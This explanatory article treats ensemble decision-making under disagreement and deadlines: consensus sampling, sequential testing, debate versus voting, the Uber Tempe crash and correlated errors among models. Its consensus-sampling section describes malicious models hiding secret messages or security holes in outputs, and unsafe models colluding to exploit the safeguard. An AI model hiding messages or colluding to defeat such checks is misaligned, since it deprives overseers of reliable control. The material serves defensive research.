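They designed it for faults that no judge could reliably spot by examining the output. For example, a malicious model might hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program. But the malicious model is far more likely than an honest one to produce that particular output, and comparing the probabilities the models assign to it shows the difference.

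#### How consensus sampling works

The designers choose two numbers. One is s, the number of models they are prepared to assume are safe, without knowing which ones. The other is R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Choose one of the models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Find the probability that every model gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accept the answer with the resulting probability.

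If the system accepts an answer, it returns it and stops. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models can give the answers X, Y and Z, and the designers assume that two of the models are safe, so s = 2.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average of all three | 0.383 | 0.317 | 0.300 |
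| Average of the two smallest | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance if drawn | 72% | 71% | 0% |

The chance of drawing X in a given round is 0.383, and the chance of then accepting it is 0.275 / 0.383. The chance of both is therefore 0.275, which is the average of the two smallest probabilities the models assign to X. The corresponding figure for Y is 0.225. The system never returns Z, because two models assign it zero probability. If the system used the answer of a randomly chosen model, it would return Z 30 percent of the time.

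Each round therefore has a 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.5 chance of producing an answer. The chance of abstaining is 50 percent after one round, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three. In general, if A is the chance of producing an answer in one round, the chance of abstaining is

(1 − A)ᴿ.

The results depend heavily on s. With s = 1, the system uses only the smallest probability for each answer, so A falls to 0.1 and three rounds end in abstention 73 percent of the time. With s = 3, it accepts every answer and returns Z as often as a random choice of model would.

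#### The risk bound

Kalai and colleagues prove that

chance of an unsafe answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average probability that any s models assign to it, including the s safest. Adding this up over all the unsafe answers limits the chance of returning an unsafe answer in one round. Over R rounds, that limit grows by a factor of at most R.

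If the two safe models each produce an unsafe answer once in a million requests, three rounds raise the limit on the chance of returning an unsafe answer to three in a million, no matter what the third model does. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, because the limit holds for every possible set of unsafe answers. But it depends on the designers being right about how many models are safe. If two of the three models share a fault, the method can return the faulty answer without warning.

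Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the system abstains, provided that most of the models are safe and their answers overlap. In the example, the overlap between models 1 and 2 is the sum of the smaller of their probabilities for each answer, or 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The theorem implies that A is at least 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. Model 3 can lower A to that limit by giving X and Y no probability, which raises abstention after three rounds from 12.5 percent to a maximum of 16.6 percent.

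Real language models may overlap far less. Two honest models can word the same long answer differently, and small differences multiply over hundreds of words. Overlap is much easier to achieve with short answers from a fixed list. If two safe models out of three overlap by only 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of abstaining after R rounds will not exceed 0.9ᴿ. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, and the risk limit is then 44 times the safe models' average risk.

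In their experiment on images, Kalai and colleagues used 30 prompts and three sources of pictures, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. But with only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could still be as high as about 12 percent. The malicious source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture zero.

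#### Abstention with a deadline

A deadline limits the number of rounds. If each round took half a second, the car's 1.6 seconds would allow three rounds, and the system in the example would abstain 12.5 percent of the time. If each took 0.8 seconds, there would be time for only two, and the system would abstain 25 percent of the time. Running the rounds at the same time on several computers would reduce the delay, but the risk limit would still grow with the number of rounds.

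Consensus sampling has a more basic problem in the car example. Suppose each model gives a probability of 1 to the action it recommends, which is "brake" for A and "continue" for B and C. With s = 2, the system can never return "brake", because two models give it no probability. After three rounds, it returns "continue" 87.5 percent of the time and abstains otherwise. It rejects A's warning just as it rejected the answer Z. Rejecting a lone answer is sensible if it may come from a malicious model, but dangerous if it may come from the only model that has detected the person.

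The designers would also need a second default, such as braking, for abstentions. Whether the car braked for this object would then depend on chance. For a chatbot, returning nothing may fully solve the problem, although a missing answer can also do harm.

#### An attack and a repair

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) shows how malicious models can exploit the method by working together. They give very low probabilities to safe answers, which makes the system less likely to accept those answers. The system then abstains more often, and a larger share of the answers it returns is unsafe.

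The proposed repair, Reliable Consensus Sampling, never abstains. It records rejected answers and, if every round fails, shortlists those that came closest to acceptance. It then returns the one with the most support from the models that rate it highest. In tests on simulated models, the share of requests that ended with an answer from a safe model rose from 20 to 83 percent, and from 1.5 to 68 percent when the unsafe models colluded.

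Most of that gain came from replacing abstentions with answers, and some of the new answers were bad. If the published rates cover all the runs, the share of requests answered by an unsafe model also rose, from about 8 to 17 percent, and from about 16 to 32 percent under collusion. In the example with X, Y and Z, the repaired method would return Z about 8 percent of the time, whereas the original never does. The original is the better choice when abstaining is harmless, but the repair may be worth the extra unsafe answers when abstaining is harmful, especially since under collusion more than 90 percent of the answers the original returned came from unsafe models.

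## When waiting for more agreement is worth the delay

A system that has time left can wait before applying any of the four rules, in case another reading or round of discussion resolves the disagreement. Waiting is worthwhile only while the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the loss from the delay.

In the braking example, the car's best immediate action is to brake, with an expected loss of 7.8. Suppose the car could first take one more independent reading that is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the object is. Following that reading has an expected loss of

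0.22 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.78 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.98,

so the reading is worth about 4.8 units if the car can still stop afterward. A reading that is right only 70 percent of the time is worth nothing. Even if it indicates a harmless object, the probability of a person falls only to 0.108, which is still above the threshold of 0.091, so the car brakes whatever the reading shows. Here a reading must be right more than about 74 percent of the time before it can change the decision.

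The cost of waiting is easy to see, because the car covers 20 metres every second.

| Time waited | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 40 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 10.0 m/s², more than the car can manage |

Each half-second of delay makes the stop harsher for the passengers and for anyone behind. After 1.6 seconds, the harm from waiting rises sharply because the car can no longer stop in time. If it starts braking at 2 seconds, it hits the object at about 11 metres per second.

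### Wald's sequential test

The classic rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. The test that Wald (1945) presented in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* keeps a running score of how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. Each reading multiplies the score by how likely that reading would be if the object were a person, divided by how likely it would be if the object were harmless. The test stops when the score reaches an upper or a lower threshold:

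upper = (1 − β) / α, lower = β / (1 − α),

where α is the acceptable chance of calling a harmless object a person, and β is the acceptable chance of the opposite mistake. If both are 5 percent, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

A reading that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies or divides the score by 4. A lead of two readings gives a score of 16, which is not enough, but a lead of three gives 64, so the test stops there. If the readings are independent, the test takes 4.8 readings on average and gives the right answer 98.5 percent of the time. A vote on a fixed number of readings would need 11 to be as accurate. At a tenth of a second per reading, the car would travel about 10 metres during an average test and 22 metres during the fixed vote.

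Wald's test saves time on average but sets no limit on how long a particular case can take. If each reading took 0.3 seconds, only five would fit before the deadline, and in 23 percent of cases neither side would be three ahead by then.

A deadline also changes where the thresholds should be. Suppose each further reading is right 80 percent of the time and adds a loss of 0.5 units because the eventual stop will be harsher. The designers can find the best thresholds by working backward from the deadline. With no readings left, the car should brake if the probability of a person, p, is above 0.091. With one left, the expected loss is 100p for driving on, 10(1 − p) for braking, and 2.5 + 18p for taking the reading and following it. Taking the reading is best when p is between 0.030 and 0.27. Repeating the calculation gives the thresholds for two readings.

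| Readings that still fit | Drive on if p is below | Take another reading | Brake if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | in between | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.030 | in between | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.091 | never | 0.091 |

When p is 0.22, the car should wait if it has time for one or two readings and brake if it has time for none. Its expected loss is 4.5 with two readings available, 6.5 with one and 7.8 with none.

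*Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu) proves that the best thresholds move closer together over time and eventually meet, even when the exact deadline is unknown. The proof assumes that both kinds of wrong answer are equally bad and that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. If missing it were less bad than guessing, letting the time run out might be the better choice, and the thresholds could move apart. For the car, missing the deadline means driving into whatever is there, so the second assumption is reasonable.

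The small penalty for each reading matters too. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that have a deadline but no penalty for waiting until then. When the readings have bell-curve noise, the best such test never reports a detection before the deadline. A car designed on that assumption would always brake at the last possible moment, with no margin for slow brakes or a wet road.

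Language-model systems use similar tests to decide how many answers to collect. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to the two most frequent answers and stops once one clearly leads. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) add a fixed budget of samples and let the system decline a question if the budget looks too small to settle it. On school mathematics problems, their practical version used 22.3 percent fewer samples than always taking eight, but declined 18.8 percent of the questions. They warn that the method identifies the model's most common answer, which may not be correct. When that answer is wrong, more samples only increase the system's confidence in it.

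### Why a system cannot insist on agreement

No procedure in which models exchange messages until they agree can guarantee a decision if messages can take any length of time to arrive, one computer may stop working, and the procedure makes no random choices. The computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985).

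When a computer is silent, the others cannot tell whether it has failed or is only slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson show that every procedure for reaching agreement despite such a failure has a starting position from which either decision is possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. From there, messages can keep arriving in an order that leaves both decisions open, so the computers may never decide even though every message eventually arrives.

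The theorem rules out guaranteed agreement but still allows agreement in most cases. Procedures that make random choices can reach agreement with probability 1, though with no fixed limit on how long they take. The theorem also doesn't apply when a single computer counts the models' votes by its own clock, but if that computer fails, the votes go uncounted. Even on a perfect network, two models that interpret the same image differently may never agree.

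Practical systems therefore set a time limit and, once it expires, go ahead without any model that has not responded. A longer limit loses fewer good votes, but the vehicle travels another 2 metres for every tenth of a second of added waiting.

### Keeping an answer ready

A time limit is useful only if the system has an answer when time runs out. An "anytime algorithm" is a procedure that always has a complete answer and improves it while time remains. It replaces the old answer only when the new one is complete, so an interruption never leaves it with a partial result.

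An ensemble can update its decision whenever a model reports. Suppose B reports after 0.2 seconds, C after 0.5 seconds and A after 1.2 seconds. The average probability of a person after each report is 0.04, 0.03 and 0.22, so the ensemble stores "continue" until A reports, then changes it to "brake". If A took half a second longer, "continue" would still be stored at the deadline.

An answer that is ready is therefore not necessarily safe. The designers could instead store "brake" at the start and let the system replace it only after all three models have reported. The car would then brake if A were late, but there would be more false alarms whenever a model is slow.

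### Slowing down to buy time

The car can also extend the deadline by braking lightly. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared from the start, it can wait about 2.5 seconds before it must brake hard, instead of 1.6, because it covers less road each second and needs less room to stop. If the object is identified as a bag after one second, the car has slowed only from 20 to 18 metres per second and can speed up again.

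The extra time is worth having only if the system can use it. In the example with thresholds, time for a second reading reduces the expected loss from about 6.5 to 4.5. If light braking provides that time, it is worthwhile as long as the braking itself adds less than about 1.9 units of loss. With a truck close behind, it might add more, although the brake lights would also warn the truck's driver.

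A car that brakes lightly still needs a rule for when to brake hard, so light braking is not a compromise between braking and continuing. If the car kept braking at 2 metres per second squared and never made a further decision, it would hit the object at about 12.6 metres per second.

Similarly, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for a minute without refusing it, and a software agent can prepare a deletion without carrying it out. Such steps work best when they cause little disruption and are easy to undo.

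### Another round of debate or an immediate vote

For language models, waiting often means letting them read one another's answers and reconsider. *Debate or Vote* gives a theoretical reason to expect little from this. In its model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, picks answers at random in proportion to the tallies, and adds its peers' answers to them. Suppose an agent's tally is 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. If its peers are equally accurate, five of their answers add on average 3 to the right tally and 2 to the wrong one, which leaves the agent at 60 percent. In this model, discussion can help or hurt in a particular case, but it doesn't change accuracy on average.

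The experiments in the same paper were even less favourable to debate. With five agents based on the model Qwen2.5-7B, an immediate vote scored an average of 76.9 percent across seven tests. Debates of two, three and five rounds averaged 73.8, 71.1 and 70.5 percent, so the two longer debates did slightly worse than a single agent, which averaged 72.1 percent. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, the two-round average rose to 76.3 percent, still just below the vote.

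Newer and stronger models show a similar pattern. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together on about 200 multiple-choice knowledge questions and 200 school mathematics problems.

| | Knowledge: accuracy | Knowledge: time | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate vote | 94.4% | 12.0 s | 99.0% | 10.0 s |
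| Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 52.5 s | 99.0% | 42.2 s |
| Debate stopped by Wald's test | 94.2% | 116.1 s | 97.0% | 12.1 s |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and the vote's scores were already too high to improve much. The differences in time are large. Even the immediate vote took 10 to 12 seconds, so this ensemble would be too slow to decide whether a vehicle should brake.

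For the last row of the table, another call to Claude scored how closely the agents agreed after each round, and Wald's test was applied to the scores to determine when to stop. In Morandi's trial runs on the mathematics problems, the scores averaged 0.85 when the agents' final answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, so the test could usually stop the debate after one round. On the knowledge questions, the scores averaged 0.93 when the answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. Because the scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, 99.5 percent of these debates ran to the limit of eight rounds.

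A fair comparison should also give debate and voting the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) did this with 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the paper compared debate with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model. Across four tasks, a single agent averaged 80.4 percent, debate 84.4 percent and the vote 84.8 percent. Debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process), mostly because agents reread the discussion. A model can also generate the nine independent answers at the same time, whereas each round of debate has to wait for the one before.

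If a system uses debate, one exchange is probably enough. In Ferreira and colleagues' test of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent before any exchange to 87.2 percent after one, then stayed level through five rounds. They also found that long discussions had exceeded the amount of text some models could handle, without any warning. Debate's 1.8-point deficit disappeared once they corrected this, so studies that missed the problem may have underrated debate.

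*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) also focuses on limited space. When reading and reasoning share a fixed number of tokens, every message from another agent leaves fewer for reasoning. Suppose each agent has 1,000 tokens, the question and instructions use 100, and each message uses 150. An agent in a group of three has 600 tokens left for reasoning, and an agent in a group of seven has none. In the paper's experiments, voting matched or beat debate in 93 percent of 980 comparisons. The advantage was greatest when tokens were scarce and almost disappeared when they were plentiful. The paper also cites a study by Wunderlich and colleagues that found the opposite when each agent had its own token allowance.

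Some evidence favours another round. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found that two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of groups of five on school mathematics problems from 34.1 to 61.9 percent. But the gain was almost the same with one peer as with 29, which suggests it didn't depend on hearing many opinions. The agents had to give their first answer before explaining it, so revision was also their first chance to reason. Giving a single agent five times as many tokens raised its accuracy by 12.4 points. Revision didn't help on rough numerical estimates, where agents have no intermediate steps to check.

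Agents can also reconsider alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that groups of ten small models used computation more efficiently when each model revised its answer separately than when they read one another's reasoning, which sometimes led them to abandon correct answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, more rounds of discussion before a vote slightly reduced accuracy on the one set of questions tested. Consensus procedures in that paper finished in an average of 1.42 rounds, compared with 3.38 for voting, but only because voters had to discuss the question for three rounds first.

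These results come mostly from questions that every agent could read in full. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier research found the clearest benefits from debate when participants had different information. If one model has a camera view that the others lack, a message describing that view may be worth the delay. Motger and colleagues caution that studies of debate are hard to compare because many do not report important design choices. For a system with seconds to act, an immediate vote is still the better starting point, and a round of debate is worth adding only if tests on the system's own task show a gain.

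### What the delay caused in Tempe

The Uber crash in Tempe shows that a system can wait several seconds and gain almost no information. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the software's assessments of the pedestrian as the car approached at about 20 metres per second.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary, outside the car's path |
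| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

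At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It suppressed braking for the one second that Uber allowed for checking, then sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed the software to use maximum braking only if that would prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only afterward.

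The classification failure was the most serious. Uber later replayed the sensor data through revised software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, from about 88 metres away. At that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at only 2.3 metres per second squared. The original software had sensor data for most of that time, but in terms of Wald's test, each change of label reset the score. It therefore could not combine the successive positions into evidence that something was crossing the road, which would have been true whether the object was a bicycle or a vehicle. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so more time might not have produced the right label.

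The one-second suppression began when the car could no longer stop within the software's braking limit, so the suppression alone did not turn a near miss into a collision. Without it, the warning and gradual slowdown would have started a second earlier, but the software would still have withheld maximum braking. If the software had kept the suppression but allowed maximum braking, the car would have had 0.2 seconds to brake, slowing by at most 1.4 metres per second.

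Removing both could have made the impact less severe. If the car had braked at its limit of 7 metres per second squared for the last 1.2 seconds before the original impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at less than 8 metres per second instead of about 17. But the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second, and with that limit in place the impact speed would still have been about 15 metres per second. These estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

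Avoiding false alarms is a legitimate reason to wait. Uber's mistake was to use the same one-second delay no matter how little time was left before impact. With four seconds left, the car had time for a one-second check, but with 1.2 seconds left, it could no longer come to a full stop whatever the check found.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. It names the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor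 safety practices as a contributing cause.

After the crash, Uber ended the suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could not prevent a collision, and let braking increase four times as quickly. The software also began keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber and Volvo agreed on when each system's braking command would take priority. In Uber's simulation, the revised car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, where a car needs much less room to stop and can wait longer before it brakes.

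## Whether the models' errors are independent

Another reading, vote or alarm is useful only if it adds information. In the braking example, B and C recommend continuing and A recommends braking. Suppose each model is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, A is right in only 10 percent of the cases in which B and C agree against it. But suppose B and C use the same camera, and half of each model's errors come from glare that makes both wrong at once. Each is still right 90 percent of the time, but A is right in about 36 percent of the cases in which B and C agree against it. Counting votes does not distinguish the two situations, because the result is 2–1 in both.

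### The effective number of voters

Correlated errors reduce what statisticians call the effective number of voters. For N equally accurate models, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models always err together.

The formula comes from how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case. If each of N independent models is wrong with probability e, the variance of that share is e(1 − e)/N. A correlation of r between the models' errors multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)r, so the share varies as much as it would with fewer independent models. For 15 models with r = 0.5, the variance is eight times as large, so they count as 15/8, or fewer than two, independent models.

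| Number of models | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

However many models the designers add, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

But it measures how steady the vote is, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough majority will be right if shared causes never push the models' accuracy below one half. Suppose every model is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog, with independent errors within each condition. Their errors are correlated because they all err more in fog, but a large majority is almost always right in both conditions. If their accuracy in fog were 40 percent, a large majority would almost always be wrong there.

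### When all three models share a cause of error

Suppose three models are each right 90 percent of the time, and half of each one's errors come from a common cause that makes all three wrong at once. This happens in 5 percent of cases. In the other 95 percent, each model errs independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The majority is then wrong with probability

3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³ ≈ 0.008.

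Overall, the vote is wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 0.058. It is right about 94.2 percent of the time, compared with the 97.2 percent that Condorcet's theorem gives for independent models. Adding more models with the same weakness can't raise the vote's accuracy above 95 percent. The correlation between the models' errors is about 0.47, so the three models are equivalent to roughly one and a half independent ones.

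Shared errors also make alarm counts less reliable. In the earlier alarm table, acting on a single alarm missed only about 0.1 of the 1,000 hazards in a million cases, because three independent models rarely miss the same one. If half of each model's misses had a common cause, the same rule would miss about 25. Requiring fewer alarms can't help when no model reports the hazard.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

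The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer takes a vote on the outputs. The high reliability expected of this method depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

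Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

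Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Programs from the two universities often failed together, so the shared failures did not come from one university's teaching. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

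Knight and Leveson tested a single, fairly small program and concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with programs written by AI, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Voting among these programs was more reliable on average than using a single one, so voting can improve reliability even when programs share faults.

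### How often language models err together

Asking one model repeatedly adds very little. In the tests by Fortuna and Bertalanič, the correlation between repeated answers from the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, so 30 answers were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. Varying the instructions doesn't necessarily help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an effort to make one model's errors on competition mathematics less alike by assigning each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, but this did not improve the vote.

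Different models' errors are more independent than those of copies of one model, but less independent than having different makers might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 33 percent and 13 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

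In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern among newer models. Each model judged which of two answers was better. The table shows the results on 400 pairs for five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and for a mixture of six leading models and the five open-weight ones.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation (r) | Effective number | Accuracy of the vote |
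|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 leading | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 11 mixed | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from three companies, yet their vote was barely more accurate than their average member was alone. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three versions of Google's Gemini. The mixed group provided the most independent evidence but was less accurate than the leading three, because many of its members were weak. On a second set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were not far ahead, the mixed group was more accurate, scoring 71.3 percent to the leading three's 68.0 percent.

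Hossain and colleagues also show that r can mislead. Because it is an average over all pairs of models, it can hide a few that fail together. The researchers altered the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together on up to 20 percent of the pairs they judged. The correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The judges looked more independent, although only 79 percent of their strongest majorities were now right.

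A majority vote can also do worse than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The models had an obvious common reason to miss some of the hardest questions, which depended on a document they had not received or a ruling too recent for their training data.

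Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on correlated errors, and they are largely right. If the models' errors were independent, 15 models with the same average accuracy, about 75 percent, would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. But the vote also gave a model that scored 0.577 the same weight as the best model, and the vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign of how much knowledge the vote wasted, but it is weak evidence because at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on 98.7 percent of questions.

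In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured correlations for yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to the car's. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. In their analysis, each model has a hidden score with a shared part and a private part, and the model errs when its score crosses a cutoff. The correlation between two models' hidden scores, ρ, is higher than the correlation between their errors. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

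If ρ is the same for every pair and each model is right with probability p, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is 4.9 percent, about half of a single model's error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that, under similar assumptions, even the best possible way of combining the answers cannot do better than this limit.

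### When wrong answers scatter

A vote can pick the right answer even when most of the models are wrong, if the wrong models disagree with each other. Suppose four of ten models are right. If the other six all give different wrong answers, the right answer wins with four votes to one for each of the others. If five of the six give the same wrong answer, the right answer loses 5 to 4.

The figures of 60 and 87 percent above suggest that wrong answers to multiple-choice questions often don't scatter enough. Making them scatter more is not sufficient. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of one model's answers, at least one answer was more likely to be right, but the vote was no more accurate. Wrong answers can't scatter at all if a car can only brake or continue, because only one of those actions is wrong.

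Averaging numerical estimates is more promising, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined rough estimates from five small models by different developers, the error was 26 percent lower than the average member's and also lower than the best member's. But on questions with a single right answer, their best five-model team scored 83.2 percent, below the 86.8 percent of its strongest member. This modestly favours averaging the car's probabilities over counting recommendations, although estimating quantities is a different task from recognising a person.

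### Counting by family

If some models are near-copies, designers can give the group a single vote. Suppose three of five detectors are versions of one model and recommend continuing, while two unrelated detectors recommend braking. A plain vote is 3–2 for continuing, but counting the three versions as one vote makes it 2–1 for braking.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this with 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, and five belonged to the same one. The average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them on the main test, and a related formula put the effective number at between 2.5 and 3.6 across three tests. Bugaud compared several ways of counting (scores in percent):

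| | General images | Text in images | Reasoning about scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.3 | 82.9 | 64.3 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 86.7 | 85.9 | 64.0 |
| One weighted vote per family | 86.6 | 85.3 | 64.2 |
| Reduced weight for large families | 86.9 | 86.1 | 64.3 |
| Trained classifier | 87.4 | 86.5 | 66.5 |

On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the accuracy-weighted vote was wrong. Family voting, which gives each model family one vote, got 18 to 26 percent of these questions right. The gain largely disappeared elsewhere. On general images, family voting corrected 375 wrong answers but changed 404 right answers to wrong ones. It did worst on text in images, where two models scored below 50 percent and their families gained influence.

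A softer correction, which divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, worked better. Five related models together then count as about 2.6 models, instead of five or one. The correction also favours families with a strong member. It improved on the accuracy-weighted vote in all three tests, but by at most 0.3 points. The classifier gained up to 2.5 points by learning from questions with known answers when to trust each candidate answer.

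Bugaud also kept only the best model from each family. These eight models scored within 0.1 points of all 17 on general images, matched them on scenes, and scored 0.7 points lower on text. For a system with little time or computing power, dropping near-copies may be more useful than reweighting them.

### Choosing models for diversity

If errors were independent, the best five models would be the five most accurate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves this and gives a method for choosing models when errors are not independent. The method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one that provides the most new information about the right answer, given the models already chosen.

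On medical questions reworded as true or false, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate. The method chose models from four developers, whereas ranking by accuracy put four OpenAI models first. On general-knowledge questions, the error rate with six models was 14.1 percent instead of 14.9. These gains are small, and in one of the medical runs the best single model had an error rate of about 16.9 percent.

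A rival method that penalised models for giving similar answers did worse. It brought in weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3 percent on the medical questions. Using all 13 available models raised the error rate on the general-knowledge questions to 17.1 percent, mainly because 13 yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, most of which were too rare in the past data to learn from.

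Designers who have chosen their models can still adjust the number of votes required. Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of their cases, chose the number of votes with the lowest expected loss, and tested it on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Setting the number according to how serious each kind of mistake was, while treating errors as independent, cut this to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations cut it to 50.77. So more than four fifths of the improvement came from weighing the seriousness of mistakes, which designers can do before measuring any correlation.

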